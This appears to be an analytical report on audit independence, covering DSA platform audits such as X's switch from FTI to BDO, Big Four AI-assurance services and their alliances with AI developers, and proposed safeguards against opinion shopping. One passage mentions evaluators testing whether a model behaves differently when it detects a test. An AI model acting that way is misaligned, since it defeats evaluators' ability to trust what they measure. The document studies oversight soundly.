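Unsettled law is a poor explanation for the disclaimers. The same firms gave favourable conclusions on the same risk duties to platforms that were not under investigation, and the law was just as unclear for those platforms. Auditors can still point out that there are no agreed benchmarks for systemic risks. Some platforms had raised a related objection before the audits began. Booking.com, for example, argued that other fields generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects. Holznagel accepts that auditors would sometimes interpret the law differently, but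 compares this to disagreement between lower courts, which can help to settle what a law means.

The DSA lets auditors leave out a point if they explain why they could not audit it. Terzis and colleagues had predicted that auditors would use this clause to avoid difficult social questions. In the first round, auditors mostly did give conclusions on those questions, but largely by checking whether the platform had followed and documented a procedure.

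### How X changed its auditor

FTI's audit of X departed from this practice. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks, but FTI, which began work in March 2024, still gave conclusions on the risk duties. In August 2024 it issued a negative overall opinion. It found that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems or of its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It also judged X's measures against systemic risks ineffective, citing weak age checks among other faults. According to Albert, no other auditor in that round gave a negative conclusion on the risk duties.

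X accepted some of FTI's advice. Its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) lists repairs to contact pages that FTI had found hard to use. FTI also thought X enforced its rules inconsistently on accounts with many followers, but X declined to change how it did so. Albert reports that X also rejected the recommendations on systemic risks because the law was uncertain and the Commission might disagree with FTI.

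X then hired BDO for the 2025 audit. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO gave no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation, including the main risk duties, because it had not seen the reasoning behind the Commission's case. All its other conclusions were positive or positive with comments. For 14 duties, including the suspension of users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, X reported no relevant events, so BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures.

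BDO's overall opinion was still negative, solely because of the ten missing conclusions. X therefore received a negative opinion two years in a row, the first time because its auditor had found serious faults and the second because BDO had not tested the duties in question.

Albert asks whether this is already a case of audit capture. The sequence fits the warning about the client-pays model, but it is only one case, and X may have had other reasons for the change, such as price. X may also have complied less than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges, so FTI's negative conclusions do not prove that FTI was stricter than EY would have been. The disclaimers are better evidence, because FTI and BDO both audited X while the Commission was investigating X's handling of systemic risks, and only FTI reached conclusions on those risks.

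Strict auditors do not always lose the client. In 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir, so Pornhub evidently did not drop FTI after the first bad rating. Wikipedia kept its auditor in 2025 and went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service.

FTI's audit was more lenient than the regulator on at least one point. It found that X's public archive of advertisements complied with the DSA, though it recommended a better search function. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. Auditors fear being contradicted by a regulator in this way, and the case shows that an auditor willing to criticise its client can still miss a serious breach.

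Neither FTI nor BDO is a Big Four firm, so X's switch is weak evidence about concentration. It is better evidence about the client-pays model and the norms auditors share. Concentration may have helped the Contact Group's advice spread, because three of its members did nearly all the first audits. But a professional body could give the same advice to hundreds of small firms, and X needed only one auditor willing to follow it.

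### ChatGPT's first audit

The DSA will soon require an audit of ChatGPT, a leading AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

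OpenAI's first audit will probably fall due around the end of 2027. X's first audit covered the year starting 24 August 2023, four months after X was designated, and FTI delivered its report within days of the year's end. Platforms then have three months to publish the report, so on the same timetable OpenAI would publish by about the end of March 2028.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the audit will cover ChatGPT's search function. If the auditor repeats EY's statement about algorithms, it will give no assurance on the design and operation of the language model that writes the answers. If the Commission opens an investigation before the audit, an auditor that follows the Contact Group's advice may withhold conclusions on the points at issue.

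OpenAI will choose its DSA auditor and may pick the firm that audits its accounts. A firm will be ineligible if it has sold OpenAI advice on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit. That ban covers what a firm sells to OpenAI, so a firm that buys or resells OpenAI's products would be ineligible only if doing so breached the DSA's general requirement of independence.

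## The large firms' entry into AI assurance

OpenAI will need an outside auditor well before its first DSA audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire one by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the audits to finish. It adds deadlines to a September accord that President Trump called "morally binding" but that had no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

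Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. But without such rules, a developer can satisfy the accord with either a thorough investigation or a narrow review by a firm that helped design its controls.

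### What the Big Four sell

All four firms have launched or expanded AI assurance services since mid-2025. PwC launched its services in the United States in June 2025 (PwC, 2025) and in the UK in July (PwC UK, 2025). KPMG launched its services that September (Bramwell, 2025). EY announced its services in April 2026 (EY, 2026), and Deloitte expanded its own in August (Deloitte, 2026).

| Firm | What it examines | Criteria it names | Opinion or advice |
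|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Controls around AI systems | ISO 42001 (in Canada) | Signed reports and certificates, with advice sold separately |
| KPMG | Models, controls and the behaviour of AI agents | SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT, HITRUST | Both |
| EY | Governance, risk management and controls | SOC and ISO standards, on a separate list of services | Both |
| Deloitte | Governance, models and controls | SOC and unnamed certifications | Both, in one offering |

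Most of these criteria are about information security or management, and few define what makes a model safe. SOC reports, which only accountants can issue, cover a service provider's internal controls, such as those over the security and privacy of customers' data. FedRAMP, SWIFT and HITRUST are security schemes for government cloud services, bank messaging and health data respectively. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. PwC Canada began certifying clients against it in February 2026, according to Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026).

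An auditor's opinion on controls can be correct and still reveal little about the model. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications and states that an employee reviews every rejection. An auditor could sample 100 rejections, find a reviewer's sign-off on each and give a clean opinion. The model might still be rejecting creditworthy applicants from one district, and the reviewers might be approving its decisions without reading them.

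Finding that out requires testing the model itself. The firms offer this too, but PwC UK lists tests of accuracy, fairness and robustness under its advisory services, separately from its formal assurance. KPMG also separates hands-on testing from attestation, the service that ends in a signed conclusion.

The firms are cautious partly because of liability. In Kissin (2025), *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. He noted that models change over time and do not always respond the same way, and that an auditor could face large claims if a product it had approved failed.

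The client also has a say in what the auditor checks. An executive at an audit software company told the Journal of Accountancy, in *A new frontier*, that the seller of an AI system must first decide which risks it wants to guard against, and that this decision later helps determine the criteria. She calls the process "scope negotiation". The process resembles the first DSA audits, in which platforms supplied their own definitions of compliance.

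### A market with hundreds of sellers

The Big Four do not dominate AI assurance as a whole. More than 524 companies sold it in Britain in 2024 and together added about £1.01 billion to the economy, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. That is an average of about £1.9 million each. If the companies had equal shares, the HHI would be about 19, compared with about 2,410 for FTSE 350 audit fees. The true figure must be higher, but the number of companies alone is not enough to calculate it.

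The count also mixes different kinds of business. Kissin reported that AI developers provided most of the supply, and that some "assurance" was only light-touch advice. A developer that sells a testing tool does not compete with PwC for a signed opinion, and few of the 524 could examine the most advanced models. The market for auditing those models has very few buyers, like the DSA market, so it could become concentrated while the wider market stays fragmented.

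Accountants do have one legal advantage, which is that only they can perform a SOC 2 examination. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The package includes a SOC 2 examination, a certificate from AIUC and quarterly retests of the agent, so a buyer cannot use a specialist testing firm alone. That favours the profession as a whole, including its smaller firms, more than the Big Four in particular.

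### Alliances with the companies that need auditing

The Big Four also make money by helping other companies use AI developers' products. At least three of the four have alliances with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

- **Deloitte.** In October 2025 Anthropic announced that more than 470,000 Deloitte staff would get access to Claude and that 15,000 would train for a Claude certificate. The companies are also building products for regulated industries that combine Claude with Deloitte's "Trustworthy AI" framework. Deloitte's assurance services follow the same framework.
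- **PwC.** In February 2026 PwC agreed to help its clients adopt Claude, on undisclosed financial terms, according to Reid (2026), in *PwC, Anthropic Collaborate on Enterprise AI Plugins*. In May PwC (2026) announced a joint centre with Anthropic and plans to certify 30,000 of its staff on Claude.
- **KPMG.** Also in May, KPMG put Claude into the software it shares with clients and offered it to all of its more than 276,000 staff, according to Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026). Anthropic named KPMG a preferred partner.

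EY has a similar alliance with Microsoft, whose technology runs the platform EY uses for its audits.

These alliances create a conflict of interest that the usual limits on consulting don't cover. The EU's 70% cap, for example, applies to fees from the company under audit, but when PwC installs Claude at a bank, the fees come from the bank rather than Anthropic. If PwC then found a serious fault in Claude and reported it, PwC could lose work at many banks, even if Anthropic had never paid it anything. The alliances also give the firms a reason to find faults early, because a failure at a client would embarrass the firm that installed the system.

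American rules on financial audits cover such relationships. In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY from taking new public audit clients for six months because it had marketed and installed PeopleSoft's software while auditing PeopleSoft's accounts. The White House accord has no equivalent rule. Because there are so few large firms, a rule that disqualified a firm for such an alliance would leave Anthropic with at most one of the Big Four to choose from.

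US rules generally let an AI developer's financial auditor sell the developer other assurance work if its audit committee approves in advance. According to annual reports published in 2025, EY audits Alphabet and Meta, PwC audits Nvidia, and Deloitte audits Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI. EY could therefore audit both Meta's accounts and its AI safety controls, much as it already audits Alphabet's accounts and Google's DSA compliance.

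A firm may also end up assessing its own advice. KPMG's *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* offers help with setting up AI controls, as well as services to test and report on controls. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) gives company directors guidance on the accord. Neither is a breach in itself. Professional standards bar accountants from giving assurance on their own work, but a firm can sell the two services to different clients. Outsiders can check that a firm isn't assessing its own work only if they know what else it has sold to the company.

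### Help with writing the standards

The firms are also helping to write the standards they may later apply. In 2025, EY and the accountancy body ACCA published a policy paper on AI assessments. Marie-Laure Delarue, EY's global head of assurance, wrote in it that she wanted to keep working with ACCA and the International Federation of Accountants to support business leaders and policymakers, the paper's intended readers. The next April she was promoting EY's AI assurance services.

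KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI agents had earned AIUC's certificate after more than 900 technical tests. It also said it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help to shape AIUC's standard, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of "a broader assurance relationship". KPMG may therefore hold the certificate, advise on its rules and perhaps one day help to assess other companies against them.

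None of this shows capture. A standard written without experienced auditors might be impossible to audit against, and KPMG is one of hundreds of members in the consortium. Better evidence of capture would be a rule that the firms asked for and that kept competitors out or made the tests easier.

### What the large firms do well, and where they have slipped

The best argument for the large firms is that they have more to lose from a bad audit. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) made this argument about financial auditing. A firm with thousands of clients depends little on any one of them, and a scandal could drive many of the others away. A specialist that audits only frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models, might have six clients and lose a sixth of its income by upsetting one. Andersen's failure at Enron shows the limits of the argument, because Andersen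 was also a large firm with a great deal to lose.

Scale has practical benefits too. EY has 130,000 assurance staff in more than 150 countries and territories, so it could examine a company's offices and data centres around the world. Accountants also work under licences, independence rules and standards of evidence, which many AI testers lack. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, says accountants must have people with the right technical expertise on their teams, which may mean hiring engineers or working alongside them.

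Errors in the firms' own reports weaken their claim to be careful with evidence. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated welfare-penalty system. A university researcher noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of the fee, and it disclosed in the corrected report that it had used an OpenAI model. EY and KPMG withdrew reports over AI-generated errors in 2026.

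These mistakes do not prove that the firms cannot test AI systems, and a few known cases among thousands of reports are weak evidence of how common such errors are. The Australian report was also consulting work, which did not include an audit opinion or go through an audit's formal review. But checking that a source exists is one of the simplest tests of evidence, and Deloitte failed it in a report about an automated system.

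### Specialists and the problem of access

Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is outside the large firms, in non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. They test for things that a SOC report does not cover, such as how long a task a model can complete on its own, whether it could help with a cyberattack and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

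Such evaluators can still depend on the company they assess. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the fees from the client-pays inequality, but it needs the companies' permission to see internal data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant such access through individual contracts that outsiders seldom see, and developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

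An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if it charges nothing. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, but readers of a published assessment can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private, but British law gives them a right to see the company's books, and regulators can later inspect the auditors' files. METR has no comparable right, and no regulator checks its work. A Big Four firm hired under the accord would face the same problem, and the developer would also be paying it.

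### Why more auditors can make opinion shopping easier

Opinion shopping means looking for the auditor most likely to approve. Suppose a system should fail, but each auditor has a 10% chance of passing it, independently of the others. If a developer can consult four auditors, the chance that at least one would pass the system is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With fifty auditors, it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

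Real auditors rarely reveal their verdict before they are hired, and they tend to share training and methods, so the true chances would be lower. But a developer can learn a lot from an auditor's reputation and the scope it proposes. Lennox found evidence of opinion shopping in financial auditing (*Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, 2000). He estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to keep their auditor. This suggests that they made these decisions partly to avoid unfavourable opinions.

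Competition can also favor strict auditors. If customers or insurers trust only strict auditors, a developer with a safe product will pay for one, and lenient auditors will lose business. But customers and insurers must be able to tell which auditors are strict, which is hard when audit contracts and test results are private. X's switch from FTI to BDO was visible only because the EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish their audits.

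### Proposed safeguards

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including models used internally. Auditors would check a company against regulations, industry best practices and its own safety policies, and could add their own criteria. A finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed.

They also propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

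None of the authors lists a Big Four firm as an affiliation, but some work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. They therefore have their own interest in how the market develops, though several of their proposals would restrict auditors of every kind.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard contract terms, so that a developer could not shop for easier terms. In financial auditing, American public companies must also report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI developer to drop a strict auditor quietly.

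One proposal is to give auditors tiered licences and create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw them. This body could examine evidence that a developer had redacted before publication. But accreditation makes it harder for new firms to enter, which could favour the established ones.

**Limits on other work.** Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The EU limits what financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit. A similar limit for AI auditors would address ordinary consulting, but it would address the alliances only if it also counted what a firm earns by installing the developer's models for others. A weaker rule, similar to the CMA's operational split, would keep the AI auditors' pay separate from the alliance's profits.

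The authors call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The best experimental evidence on this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers checked some of the measurements by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

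Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that the client-pays model can corrupt audits and that a different system can improve them, but it does not show which change mattered most. Random assignment and central payment meant that auditors no longer risked losing a client by reporting honestly, while the repeat measurements made false reports more likely to be detected. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller benefit.

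The results may also apply only partly to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for how deceptive or dangerous a model may be. An assigned auditor could still repeat a developer's safety tests and report any differences.

A regulator could assign auditors and collect their fees from developers, as in the Gujarat pool, but the accord lets developers choose. Insurers could assign them instead, as in the proposal for company accounts that GAO considered. AIUC already sells certification, audits and insurance for AI agents together, and an insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to want strict audits. That reason is weaker for the largest disasters, because the policy limit caps the insurer's losses.
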